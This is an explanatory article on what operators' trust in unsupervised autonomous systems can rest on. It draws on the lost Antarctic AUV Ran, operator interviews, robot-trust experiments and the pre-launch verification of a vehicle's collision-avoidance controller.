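# What operator trust rests on when an autonomous system cannot be supervised in real time

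## Why some systems cannot be supervised, and what it means to trust one

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an untethered underwater robot that carries out a mission without continuous human control. Scientists, navies and offshore companies use AUVs to map the seabed, look for mines and take measurements where ships and divers cannot go, such as under floating ice. There, the operator, meaning the person or team that plans, launches and answers for a mission, can neither watch the vehicle nor call it back. Operators of spacecraft and planetary rovers are in a similar position. All of them must decide beforehand whether to rely on the machine. Researchers who study operator trust ask what that decision can reasonably rest on.

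Ran, a seven-metre AUV that belonged to the University of Gothenburg, is a well-documented case. In early 2022 an expedition took it to the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica, where the floating ice is roughly 250 to 400 metres thick. *Swirls and scoops* (Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team programmed the vehicle to dive to the seabed, follow it in beneath the ice, climb to survey the underside, then descend again and return along the seabed. It went up to 17 km into the cavity. Anna Wåhlin, who led the research, told the National Oceanography Centre (2024) that Ran worked for more than 24 hours without communication. During that time nobody on the ship could see where the vehicle was, correct its course, order it home or retrieve it.

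In January 2024, on a later expedition, Ran did not appear at its programmed rendezvous point. Searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* gives only a suspected cause, that the vehicle ran into trouble and something then kept it from getting out. The location is also uncertain, since the university reports that Ran was diving under Thwaites Glacier that month, while the National Oceanography Centre reports that it disappeared at Dotson.

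### How water and ice cut the link

Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. Extremely low frequencies can cross thousands of kilometres of ocean, but they need enormous antennas and deliver only bits per minute, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026). Light carries far more data but fades within 10 to 20 metres in typical ocean water. Satellite positioning also fails underwater because it relies on radio. Ran could take a GPS fix before it dived and after it surfaced, but in between its computer had to work out its position from onboard sensors.

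That leaves sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. Haigh, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity*, put the resulting delay at 0.67 seconds per kilometre, each way. Capacity shrinks with distance as well. At the rates that *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists, a single one-megabyte photograph takes anything from 80 seconds to more than two hours to send:

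| Distance | Acoustic data rate | One-way delay | Time to send a 1 MB photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | Up to 100 kbit/s | Up to 0.7 s | 80 s or more |
| 1 to 5 km | About 20 kbit/s | 0.7 to 3.3 s | About 7 min |
| 5 to 100 km | About 10 kbit/s | 3.3 to 67 s | About 13 min |
| 100 km and beyond | 1 kbit/s or less | 67 s or more | More than 2 hours |

Working links can be much slower. The AUV modem in *Multi-Band Acoustic Modem* (2014) ran at 80 to 5,000 bits per second or higher, depending on range and how sound propagated. At 80 bits per second, the photograph would take more than a day to send. Echoes from the surface and the seabed corrupt the signal, and a sharp change in water density can block it, as Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011) point out in *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*. Transmitting also drains an AUV's limited energy supply.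 *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives a figure of tens of watts for a link of several kilometres.

Engineers generally make underwater vehicles slightly buoyant so that if one loses power or communications, it floats to the surface, where a crew can find it. Under an ice shelf, the same buoyancy presses the vehicle against the underside of the ice. For *Trust your MUM*, Schmitz and Braun (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators of the Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), a large autonomous vehicle still in development. One said that in open water a vehicle can always raise a buoy and reach a satellite, but had no idea how that would work under ice.

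A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, while sound crosses 100 km of water in 67 seconds. Despite the much longer delay, a Mars rover can send photographs to Earth and stay still until it receives a reply.

### No contact, late contact and thin contact

Real-time oversight is limited when people cannot observe a system, or cannot act on what they see, quickly enough to prevent a failure. It matters which of these they cannot do, and why.

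When there is no contact at all, as when Ran was deep in the cavity, decisions made on the ship can't affect the vehicle, so better displays and more attentive staff don't help. The vehicle's own software has to handle any fault.

When contact is delayed, operators keep some influence over the mission but have very little over what the vehicle does in the next few seconds. Suppose an AUV is moving at 2 metres per second, 10 km from its ship. A report of an obstacle takes 6.7 seconds to reach the ship, and an order takes as long to go back. Even if the operator answers instantly, the vehicle travels 27 metres before the order arrives. Ran took most of its current measurements 20 to 80 metres below the ice. At that distance, an order to dodge a ridge could well come too late, but an order to skip the last leg of the survey would arrive in time.

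Contact can also be prompt enough but carry too little information for an operator to judge how the vehicle is doing. Ho and colleagues describe AUVs whose only message is a "heartbeat", a signal that the vehicle is still operating. An operator who receives it could send an order to abort but has no reason to. Some vehicles also send their position, but it often arrives tens of seconds late and is not always accurate. The position is normally the vehicle's own estimate, so if the navigation has drifted, the report repeats the error and the operator sees a vehicle exactly on course. Only a separate measurement, for instance from acoustic beacons on the seabed, would reveal the error.

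A single mission may pass through all of these conditions, with a fair link beside the ship, only a heartbeat signal some kilometres out, and no contact beneath the ice. The operator has to be able to trust the system even when there is no contact.

### Trust as a relation between a person, a system and a task

Schmitz and Braun write trust as a three-place relation, T(A₁, A₂, Φ), meaning that A₁ trusts A₂ with the task Φ. The relation includes the task because whether A₁ trusts A₂ depends on it. A team may trust an AUV to follow the seabed in open water but not within 50 metres of fractured ice. The relation is also not transitive. An operator may trust the manufacturer's engineers, and the engineers may trust their vehicle, without the operator trusting the vehicle.

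This formula comes from philosophical work on trust between people. Schmitz and Braun leave open whether an autonomous system truly acts, but argue that its effects resemble those of human action closely enough for similar standards to apply. A less demanding notion of trust is enough for an operator's decision. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how machines can give people grounds for trust, gives the example of a person working with an unmanned ground vehicle. In this example, trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the vehicle when the outcome of the mission is at stake. Such trust doesn't require good will from the vehicle, only that the vehicle could fail and that its failure would have bad consequences.

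Trust in this sense is a state of the operator. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, in the system and the people behind it, that would justify that trust. Schmitz and Braun call trust well-founded when a person trusts in response to such properties, and unfounded when the trust has no rational basis. Their interviewees looked for these properties in the supplier and the service team as well as in the machine.

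Reliability is one of them, but it is narrower. It means how consistently a vehicle or component does what it should under given conditions. An AUV that floats up every time its power fails has a perfectly reliable emergency response, but that response is of very little use under ice, which blocks the way to the surface.

Using a system is also different from trusting it. Israelsen distinguishes trust from the behaviour that may follow from it, such as approving or rejecting a vehicle's plan. If the weather is turning, a captain may hold back a vehicle that everyone trusts. A team may also send one that it half expects to lose, because the data are worth the risk. After Ran disappeared, Wåhlin said that the team had known this could happen, "even that it's a likely end for Ran". The number of launches would therefore be a poor measure of how much operators trust a vehicle.

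### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current conditions. Calibration therefore depends on the system's operating limits, meaning the conditions for which the evidence about it holds. Ran was rated to a depth of 3,000 metres, but it also had to stay within 100 metres of the seabed or the ice to navigate accurately. Successful dives close to the seabed are good evidence about the next such dive, but much weaker evidence about a long crossing in mid-water.

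The Gothenburg team's attitude to Ran seems a fair example of calibrated trust. More than 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence in the vehicle, but the team still built up each campaign in stages, starting near the seabed and outside the ice, and accepted that it might lose Ran. The loss does not by itself show that the confidence was misplaced, since anyone with calibrated trust in a risky undertaking expects to lose some vehicles.

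Ho and colleagues describe how overtrust could arise in future, when one operator is in charge of a swarm of AUVs that adapt their plan as circumstances change. The operator has to let the vehicles act on their own, and may become so complacent that he or she doesn't notice when one fails. This forecast is extrapolated largely from experiments with automation and with aircraft, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any data show how large such problems are under water.

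Their case of low trust is a real one. Navies have experimented with software that marks mine-like shapes in sonar images of the seabed, but it raises so many false alarms that sonar operators regard it as more of a burden than a help. The operators undertrust the software if they have stopped looking at marks that would lead them to real mines, but if its marks are mostly worthless, they have judged it correctly. The Canadian defence researchers were trying both to improve the algorithm, which would make the software more trustworthy, and to change how operators use it, which can at most help them rely on the software where it deserves trust.

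When a system is within reach, an operator who trusts it too little can watch it more closely, though this adds to their workload. Under an ice shelf, the operator can act on doubts only before launch, by shortening the route, widening the safety margin or cancelling the dive. If the operator trusts the system too much, nobody can notice and step in after launch.

### One fault, and the checks that could catch it

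A navigation fault from the 2022 expedition shows what each kind of check can contribute. Without GPS, Ran relied on two Doppler velocity logs, one pointing down and one up. Each log sends sound pulses to a solid surface and calculates the vehicle's speed over that surface from the echo's shift in frequency. The computer then calculates position from speed and heading over time. Wåhlin and colleagues report that the upward-looking log could not detect the ice beneath some of the fractures, and errors in the recorded position grew to as much as 300 metres.

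Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Suppose the requirement is that position error stays below 50 metres while the log is tracking a surface. The vehicle passes with the fault still present, because the requirement covers only the times when the log works. If a second requirement limits the error after two minutes without an echo, engineers can calculate the drift at their desks and find the fault months before the expedition. Verification can therefore catch this fault if someone thought of lost echoes when writing the requirements.

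Validation means checking that those requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real task and environment. Here, it would mean checking whether ice shelves give the log an unbroken surface to track. They do not, and the largest fractures at Dotson are visible in satellite images. A planner who laid the intended route over such an image could have seen where the vehicle was likely to lose its reference.

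Testing means running all or part of the system and observing the result. A test can serve verification or validation, depending on what people compare the result with. This fault would never have appeared in trials over a flat seabed. It would have appeared under a simulated ceiling with gaps, or in a dive under fractured ice, but such a dive is about as dangerous as the mission.

The remaining chance comes during the dive. A runtime monitor is software or hardware that checks the system's behaviour as it operates and can trigger a safe response, meaning whatever action the designers have chosen for when something goes wrong. A monitor could easily detect this fault within seconds, because the echo would be missing. Finding a safe response is harder. The vehicle cannot surface. It could descend until the other log found the seabed, but that may mean crossing hundreds of metres of water with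 neither surface in range while the error kept growing.

After Ran was back on deck, the team reduced the errors by reprocessing the navigation data, then compared the resulting map with fractures in a satellite image. This was soon enough for the science but would not have helped a vehicle that had missed its way out. Nobody knows whether a similar error contributed to the loss two years later.

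### Why most of the burden falls before launch

A remotely operated vehicle can be deployed with less evidence that it will work, because a pilot controls it through a cable. The pilot can respond when the current pushes the vehicle towards a wall or a sensor reading makes no sense, and so make up for defects that nobody found in the workshop. One of Schmitz and Braun's interviewees called the cable "the umbilical cord to the human being" and saw little point in building autonomous vehicles for people who want to intervene all the time. Without the cable, somebody has to replace the pilot's contributions in advance, with a rule in the software, a margin in the route or a spare component.

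Runtime monitors can take over part of the pilot's job during the mission, but their designers have to decide beforehand what a monitor should look for and what should happen when it finds it, and someone has to establish that it works. Ran's successor, due in the winter of 2026/2027, will have improved navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. Both improvements put more of the judgement on board and give the operators something new to gather evidence about before the first dive under ice.

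Some of what a supervisor would learn in real time is very hard to learn beforehand. The university describes the underside of a glacier as often completely unknown, and improving the vehicle does not change that. In 2022 the team learned part of what was missing by sending Ran on three preliminary missions along the seabed, where it measured how deep the ice reached using an upward-looking sounder with a range of 1,000 metres. Ran was just as unsupervised on these missions, but it had far more room above it. The team used the measurements to plan the dives close to the ice.

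## What operators ask for before they let a vehicle go

Before a launch, an operator has manuals, test reports, the manufacturer's assurances and perhaps some hours of watching the vehicle work. Schmitz and Braun asked potential operators of MUM which of these would persuade them. Between November 2022 and March 2023, they interviewed 21 people from fields such as marine research, ship and traffic safety, offshore energy, and teaching and simulation. The researchers asked open questions, such as which three aspects are fundamental to a person's trust in a technology, and sorted the answers into themes.

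The sample is small and, as Schmitz and Braun point out, not representative. MUM was also still in development, so the interviewees could only predict what would persuade them. Their answers are a good guide to the range of things operators may ask for, but not to how common each request is or whether an operator who received everything on the list would launch the vehicle.

### Five properties and the evidence for them

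Schmitz and Braun group the requests under explainability, transparency, redundancy, reliability and competence. Explainability concerns particular decisions. One interviewee argued that anyone responsible for the vehicle must be able to follow how it reached a decision. Transparency concerns how the vehicle works and behaves in general. Interviewees often raised it in connection with emergencies, for which they wanted a clear procedure and operators trained to follow it. One said that the operator should know the vehicle "by heart", including its weak points and limits. Another imagined a display showing MUM's plan for the day, the weather, and why the plan was expected to work.

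Interviewees wanted redundancy because nobody is on board to repair anything. They wanted two or three of whatever they considered essential, such as propulsion, navigation, sensors or tracking. If a component failed, they wanted the vehicle to reach a safe state rather than simply abort everything.

Operators mostly used "reliability" to mean few errors. One said that a mistake a week would shatter trust. Another said that a two-second delay could cause a collision in canal traffic. They also applied the word to companies. They preferred established suppliers with a good reputation, and one wanted the team that designed the vehicle to be available around the clock. Schmitz and Braun, by contrast, call a system reliable if it consistently performs its task and competent if it performs the task well, so a low error rate falls under competence.

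When discussing competence, the interviewees talked mostly about proof. Some wanted a live demonstration. Others would accept as evidence parts that had worked for years in other vehicles, adoption of MUM by competitors, randomised tests in which the system had repeatedly passed certain scenarios, or long-term studies, preferably with good documentation. One suggested that future operators should try the vehicle and that the developers should act on their feedback. Another said that the decision-making logic in particular had to be past the prototype stage.

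### Control over a vehicle that is out of reach

The interviewees disagreed about control and often contradicted themselves. Many saw why a vehicle under ice has to decide alone, yet some of them still insisted on being able to intervene at any time. One wanted the operator to be able to override all programming, even if that destroyed the system, and compared this to running a ship's engine without oil pressure to avoid going aground. This makes sense on a ship, where the officer can see the rocks, but an operator whose vehicle is deep under an ice shelf can't send the order and wouldn't know it was needed.

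People may have disagreed partly because they had different missions in mind. Someone who pictures a canal full of ships has good reason to want a stop button, and one interviewee said a vehicle can operate freely in an open area, where it endangers nobody. Schmitz and Braun consider this explanation plausible, though they found no clear sign that members of the same profession shared a view.

One interviewee described sending the vehicle to a research area a few miles away, knowing that it would leave communication range and he could no longer intervene. "But that's my decision," he said, and he still considered himself in control. Schmitz and Braun take this as a case of perceived control without actual control, and conclude that people hand over control more willingly when they keep a sense of agency. The evidence for that conclusion comes from very few interviewees, and the same man also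 asked for a "stop now" button that would work however autonomous the vehicle was. The two wishes are compatible if he wants the button while the vehicle is in range and wants to decide for himself when it leaves.

His sense of control has no effect on the vehicle once it has gone, but he is right that the launch decision is real control. A manufacturer could also misuse the finding, for example with an impressive approval screen that makes operators feel in charge but gives them no new information about the risk. Schmitz and Braun warn against increasing trust that has no rational basis. They expect that a system that doesn't deserve its operators' trust will eventually disappoint them and so lose acceptance.

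### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) offers a way to sort these requests. Lee and See reviewed studies of trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and failure would hurt them. They observe that trust takes the place of supervision where watching is impractical. In their account, people base trust in automation on three kinds of information: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether they intended the present use).

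The MUM interviewees wanted long-term studies, which is a request about performance, and they wanted to follow the vehicle's decisions, which is a request about process. Schmitz and Braun add a requirement close to purpose, that the vehicle should serve its operator's aims and not, for example, collect the operator's data for the manufacturer without permission.

An operator may know a vehicle's past performance or the process by which it works, and the difference matters a good deal when the vehicle is bound for unfamiliar ice. Ran's 40 or more missions under ice were information about performance, and they supported confidence in further missions of the same kind. A team that also knows that the vehicle works out its position from echoes off a solid surface can predict trouble beneath fractured ice before any vehicle has been there. That understanding can still be wrong or incomplete, and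 it may take a dive in those conditions to find out.

In practice, people seem to base their trust on performance, or on their impression of it. *Trust in automation. Part II* found in two experiments with a simulated industrial process that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Lee and See argue that trust based on a single kind of information tends to be fragile, and that drawing on several kinds makes it more stable. Stable trust can still be mistaken, so they also consider how specific it is. An operator with highly specific trust relies on some functions more than others and adjusts that reliance as the situation changes.

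In *The importance of trust between operator and AUV*, Johnson, Patrón and Lane (2007) were concerned that operators would not trust a vehicle that can modify its own plan and whose behaviour an observer can't predict. To bring operators closer to the process, they proposed a planning system that presents the mission in plain language and in graphics influenced by computer games, so that users can satisfy themselves that the plan is valid before a real AUV runs it. A readable plan gives an operator a better chance of noticing a waypoint on the wrong side of a ridge. If the vehicle may rewrite the plan during the mission, the plan is less informative, and the operator also needs to know which changes the software can make and under what conditions.

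### Learning to trust robots by watching them

Operators of search and rescue robots have been able to watch autonomy at work. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions based on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots search tunnels and caves for objects. Four were earlier runs in natural caves. The other 12 formed a controlled experiment at a test site in Brisbane, where three or four ground robots had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. The operator could direct or steer the robots in half of these missions, but could only watch and confirm their finds in the rest.

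The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could intervene and 81 when he could not. In interviews after the runs, the operators said they trusted the robots more and were less inclined to intervene in future. One said he had long struggled with the urge to take over "because you don't trust them", and recommended that new operators start by watching the robots run alone. He also described an earlier cave run in which the operators took over by hand because they lacked confidence, causing the robots to roll over and break hardware.

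The operators had a good deal of evidence for this trust, because they had just run the same courses themselves and could compare the robots' choices with their own. But the robots did badly on a course with a narrow constriction, where they found only 7 objects on their own, against 14 with an operator's help. This pair of missions accounts for most of the gap between the totals, so an operator who remembered only the average would expect too much of the robots at the next constriction.

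The missions were also more closely supervised than they looked to the operator. Safety pilots followed the robots and could trigger an emergency stop if one was about to damage itself or something else. Robinson and colleagues counted three safety-related events in the autonomous missions and two in the others, too few to show which approach was safer. The operators therefore learned how well the robots search with a safety pilot present, but much less about how often a robot would be lost without one. There were only two operators, both experts with about 100 runs behind them, so it is uncertain whether a newcomer would draw the same lessons.

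A four-legged robot had stayed out of a playground where one operator thought it would almost certainly have had a catastrophic fall. He called this luck and said he would believe in the robot more if he knew it could sense the danger. He had seen it perform well, but he wanted to know about the process behind that performance. Factors other than the robot's abilities can also affect reliance. An operator who had felt a stronger urge to intervene that day said the reason was either a harder course or his bad mood after earlier trouble with the robots.

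AUV operators rarely get to watch in this way. Kaeli (2017), in *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?*, describes a loop in which operators build trust as they tell the vehicle what its data mean. The narrow acoustic link slows this loop. Kaeli's solution is for onboard software to sort photographs of the seabed into classes and transmit only a typical image of each. A person can then label the classes "rocky" or "sandy". In one example, five images summarise 2,800 photographs that an AUV took in a marine sanctuary in 2003.

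Kaeli also suggests letting the vehicle return to a set number of unusual objects on each leg of a survey, which keeps the mission simple enough for the operator to follow. Both methods can show that the vehicle interprets the seabed sensibly, but they provide little evidence about whether it will find its way home. Without an acoustic link, the images would not reach the operator.

### Trust that goes beyond performance

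In the classic cases of overtrust, the crew could have intervened. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An operator cannot supervise an AUV under ice in real time, so the equivalent mistake comes earlier, when the operator approves the route.

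There is some evidence against choosing sceptical operators as a precaution. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest a possible explanation for further research, which is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

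An experiment with a robot dog shows how people's trust in a robot can fail to match its performance. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with the dog to search a 30-by-30-metre outdoor area for cubes. The ten cubes carried the key to a coded message, but only five were relevant. For some participants the dog found the right cubes, and for others it often failed. The researchers separately varied how the dog responded to participants. With some, it followed them around, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when the cube was useless. With the others, it waited at a distance and did not react. A hidden researcher controlled the dog throughout.

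The study measured cognitive trust, the belief that the robot is reliable and can do the task accurately. Students whose robot performed badly but seemed attentive reported about as much trust as students whose robot performed well. When the robot was unresponsive, poor performance reduced trust substantially. The dancing did not help the dog find any cubes, so the trust it produced was overtrust. The participants were students in a harmless game, and an experienced AUV team would probably be less swayed by such behavior. But AUVs also come with friendly interfaces and responsive service teams, and several MUM interviewees cited good support as a reason for trust.

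Explanations can have a similar effect if they don't depend on what went wrong. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants manage medicine deliveries in a hospital-like setting while also counting medication. For each delivery, they either steer the robot by remote control or let it go alone, in which case it has a 75% chance of success. After a failure, they receive a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. None of these messages changes the robot's chance of success, so if participants let the robot go alone more often after one message than after another, they are responding to the message and not to a difference in risk.

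An explanation that comes from a diagnosis can help the operator predict where the next failure is likely. For example, if an AUV's log shows that it lost its position because the echo disappeared under a fracture, the operator can plan a route around places where that is likely to happen again. This kind of explanation is useful because it may well reduce trust in a particular dive.

### How a failure changes trust

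In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) used bets to measure trust. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and stated how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). Each participant first saw a failure, a failure followed immediately by a success, or a success, and then two more successes.

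| What the robot did in the first video | Change in score after failure only | Change in score if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze before reaching the bottle | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | | +1.31 |

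Visible clumsiness reduced trust in the robot more than doing the wrong thing smoothly, although the evidence for differences between the types of failure is weak after correction for multiple tests. Of the people who saw the flask go into the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, even though the bottle was still on the table. An AUV whose navigation has drifted can likewise move steadily while surveying the wrong strip of seabed.

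Trust also recovered quickly. After the two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, although those who had seen only a failure in the first video remained somewhat less confident than the rest. Betting on the robot was reasonable, because the alternative was a coin flip that would lose half the time. An operator about to send a vehicle under an ice shelf needs to know far more than that it will probably beat a coin flip. The robot in the videos also had no true success rate to discover, because a person steered it by remote control to produce each outcome.

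Participants in other experiments were less forgiving. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot completed a delivery and fell to 57.0 after a scripted failure. Ninety percent of participants were willing to try again after one failure, and 63% after two. Optimistic participants tended to accept a single error and were largely indifferent to apologies, while pessimistic ones cared more about seeing the robot correct itself than about what it expressed.

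In the experiment reported in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), trust before a failure strongly predicted trust after it, but the failure's position in the sequence made no significant difference. This seems to contradict the effect of repeated failures, but the results may be compatible. If earlier failures have already lowered a person's trust, a statistical model that accounts for this lower trust will show little additional effect from the number of failures.

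Manor and colleagues cite work by Xu and Howard in which robots that performed well early on tended to keep people's trust, while early errors led to a lasting decline. If a vehicle has not changed, one failure in ten similar dives is the same evidence whether it came first or last. An operator whose trust depends on the order will misjudge the vehicle, and a manufacturer who starts with the easiest dives could unintentionally take advantage of this.

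### Evidence about the chance of failure

Israelsen uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. The term covers both the robot dog's dance and a vehicle's estimate of its own probability of success. An operator can ask whether a worse vehicle would have been just as likely to provide the same assurance. If so, the assurance is no evidence about the chance of failure, however much it changes the operator's feelings.

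Suppose an operator watching a live demonstration thinks the vehicle is equally likely to be good, failing on 1% of dives, or poor, failing on 10%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a successful dive raises the probability that the vehicle is good from 50% to only 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. A failed dive lowers it to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, and two successes after that raise it to only about 11%.

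On these assumptions, a single success should raise the operator's trust only slightly, while a failure should lower it sharply and for a long time. The MUM interviewee who said that a mistake a week would shatter trust was closer to this result than people who forgive a failure after two good runs. If the engineers find and repair the cause, the calculation has to start again because the vehicle has changed.

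The other kinds of evidence that Schmitz and Braun's interviewees would accept differ in the same way:

| Evidence | What it can reveal about the chance of failure | Main weakness for a mission under ice |
|---|---|---|
| Parts proven in other vehicles | How often the part fails | Conditions may differ, and parts can fail in combination |
| Randomised scenario tests | How often the system fails in those scenarios | The dangerous situation may not be among them |
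| Long-term studies | How often the vehicle fails over many missions | The vehicle, its software or the ice may have changed |
| Adoption by competitors | Whether other users have found it good enough | They may run easier missions or rely on the same reputation |
| The maker's reputation | How good its earlier products were | A new vehicle may share little with them |
| Round-the-clock support | Very little directly, though it can get faults fixed between dives | Nobody can help once the vehicle is out of contact |

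Tests in simulation and at sea provide stronger evidence when there are more of them and when they more closely resemble the mission. The maker's reputation is weaker evidence, but it is still useful because a company that has built many good vehicles is more likely to build another, and an operator with no test results has little else to go on. However, an operator can mistakenly count reputation twice, for instance by treating a competitor's purchase as independent confirmation when the competitor bought the vehicle because of the maker's name.

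Redundancy can lower the chance of failure, but operators can easily overestimate the benefit. If each of two thrusters fails on 1 mission in 20, and the failures are independent, both fail on only 1 mission in 400. But sensors that depend on the same feature of the environment don't fail independently. A second upward-looking velocity log on Ran would probably have lost the ice at the same fractures as the first. It would still have reassured an operator who didn't ask what happens when both logs lose their echo. One of the interviewees demanded this kind of knowledge of a vehicle's weak points.

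## Verifying the design and software before launch

Engineers can find many of a vehicle's weak points before it goes in the water. They list what the vehicle must do, then check its design and software against the list. They begin with the operating limits, because these determine which hazards matter. Each hazard leads to one or more requirements, and the wording of a requirement determines how engineers can check it.

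### From operating limits to requirements

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, apply these steps to a portable AUV that the National Oceanography Centre and three UK companies were developing for light underwater work. They consider a case in which the vehicle does maintenance in an enclosed pond while people work around the edge. The two main hazards are that the vehicle may collide with something or cause a splash that endangers the workers and their equipment.

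A list of hazards for the pond, such as splashes, is of very little use for a mission under an ice shelf, however thorough it is. Planners of that mission would instead list a battery too low for the way out, a vehicle pinned against the ice, or the loss of the surface that the navigation relies on.

A list of dangers to people would leave out most of what worries an AUV operator, such as losing the vehicle under ice. Siil (2021), in *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, starts from the mission's objectives. The analyst identifies the capabilities and onboard systems each objective depends on, asks how the failure of each system would affect the mission, decides how to prevent or reduce the worst effects, and then repeats the analysis. Siil did four rounds for an AUV on an imagined tourism mission.

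Other hazards start with a single electronic part. For the power supply of the pond vehicle's proximity sensor, Wei and colleagues list how each part can fail, how often it does so, and whether anything catches the failure. In their extract, the safety-related parts fail at a combined rate of 129 times per billion hours. Of these failures, 8.5 would go uncaught and defeat a safety goal. The share that is harmless or caught is therefore 1 − 8.5/129, or about 93%, which meets the example's 90% target. That result depends almost entirely on one safeguard, an error-correcting code that is supposed to catch 99% of the microcontroller's memory faults. Without it, the share would drop to 17%, so an operator who sees only the 93% should ask for evidence that the code works.

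To deal with collisions, the vehicle has a safety controller, the Last Response Engine, between the operator's commands and the autopilot. The vehicle normally travels at full speed when operating autonomously. Near an obstacle, the controller switches to a high-caution mode and slows the vehicle to 0.1 metres per second. If it detects a likely collision, it switches to an avoidance mode and manoeuvres the vehicle away. The vehicle may not run autonomously near the pond wall or just below the surface, which also reduces the risk of a splash.

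Each of these rules can be expressed as comparisons that software can evaluate. For example, the vehicle may leave operator control only if it is moving at 0.1 metres per second or less, is more than 7.5 metres from the nearest moving obstacle and more than 0.3 metres from the nearest fixed one, and is outside every exclusion zone. Turning an engineer's sentence into a formula usually takes a specialist. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to do part of this work. The engineer fills in a sentence pattern in restricted English, and a program converts it into a statement that a verification tool can check.

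The simplest check is a review, where people compare the design with the requirement. Wei and colleagues automate part of this with a script that searches the design for the required mode changes and reports an error if someone has deleted one. Analysis means calculation, as with the failure rates. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the software can reach. A proof derives the requirement from the system's definition by logical steps, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step.

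Model checking needs a limited number of states to explore. The AUV's controller compares speeds and distances, which vary continuously, so Yan and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle instead. They proved that the controller cannot deadlock, meaning it never reaches a state in which it can do nothing more.

### A stopping rule, worked through

The requirement "If the distance to an obstacle falls below d, the vehicle stops or turns away within t seconds" is too imprecise to prove. The distance could be the true distance or the last sonar reading, and the t seconds could run until the vehicle starts to brake or until it is at rest. The threshold d also has to depend on speed, because a faster vehicle needs more room.

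Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a precise version for wheeled robots, and the same arithmetic works for a vehicle in still water. The calculation uses the vehicle's current speed v, the braking b it can always achieve, its maximum acceleration A, and the longest delay ε before the controller can act on new information. This delay includes the response times of the sensors, computer and thrusters.

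In the worst case, the vehicle is heading straight for a fixed obstacle and has just decided to accelerate. It cannot reconsider for ε seconds. In that time it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε, and then it has to brake from that higher speed. Adding the distances and the times gives:

d = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

t = ε + (v + Aε)/b

Under the revised requirement, the vehicle may accelerate only while every obstacle is farther away than d, and otherwise it must brake as hard as it can. Mitsch and colleagues also let the robot steer along curves, but their rule never relies on turning to avoid a collision. The robot may turn away from an obstacle only if it could still stop before hitting it.

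Take an AUV that is moving at 2 metres per second, can brake at 0.2 metres per second squared and can accelerate at half that rate. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the delay and the current matter:

| Delay | Current towards the obstacle | Distance d | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10.0 m | 10 s |
| 2 s | None | 16.3 m | 13 s |
| 4 s | None | 23.2 m | 16 s |
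| 2 s | 0.2 m/s | 18.9 m | 13 s |

The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the mission. The invariant here is that every obstacle is farther away than v²/(2b), the distance the vehicle needs to stop from its current speed. This is true at the start, when the vehicle is at rest and clear of obstacles. When the vehicle brakes in a straight line towards an obstacle, the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin stays the same. Under the rule, the vehicle accelerates only when there is enough room for one full delay and the extra braking. The invariant therefore holds whatever the controller does, so the vehicle can always stop in time and never hits an obstacle.

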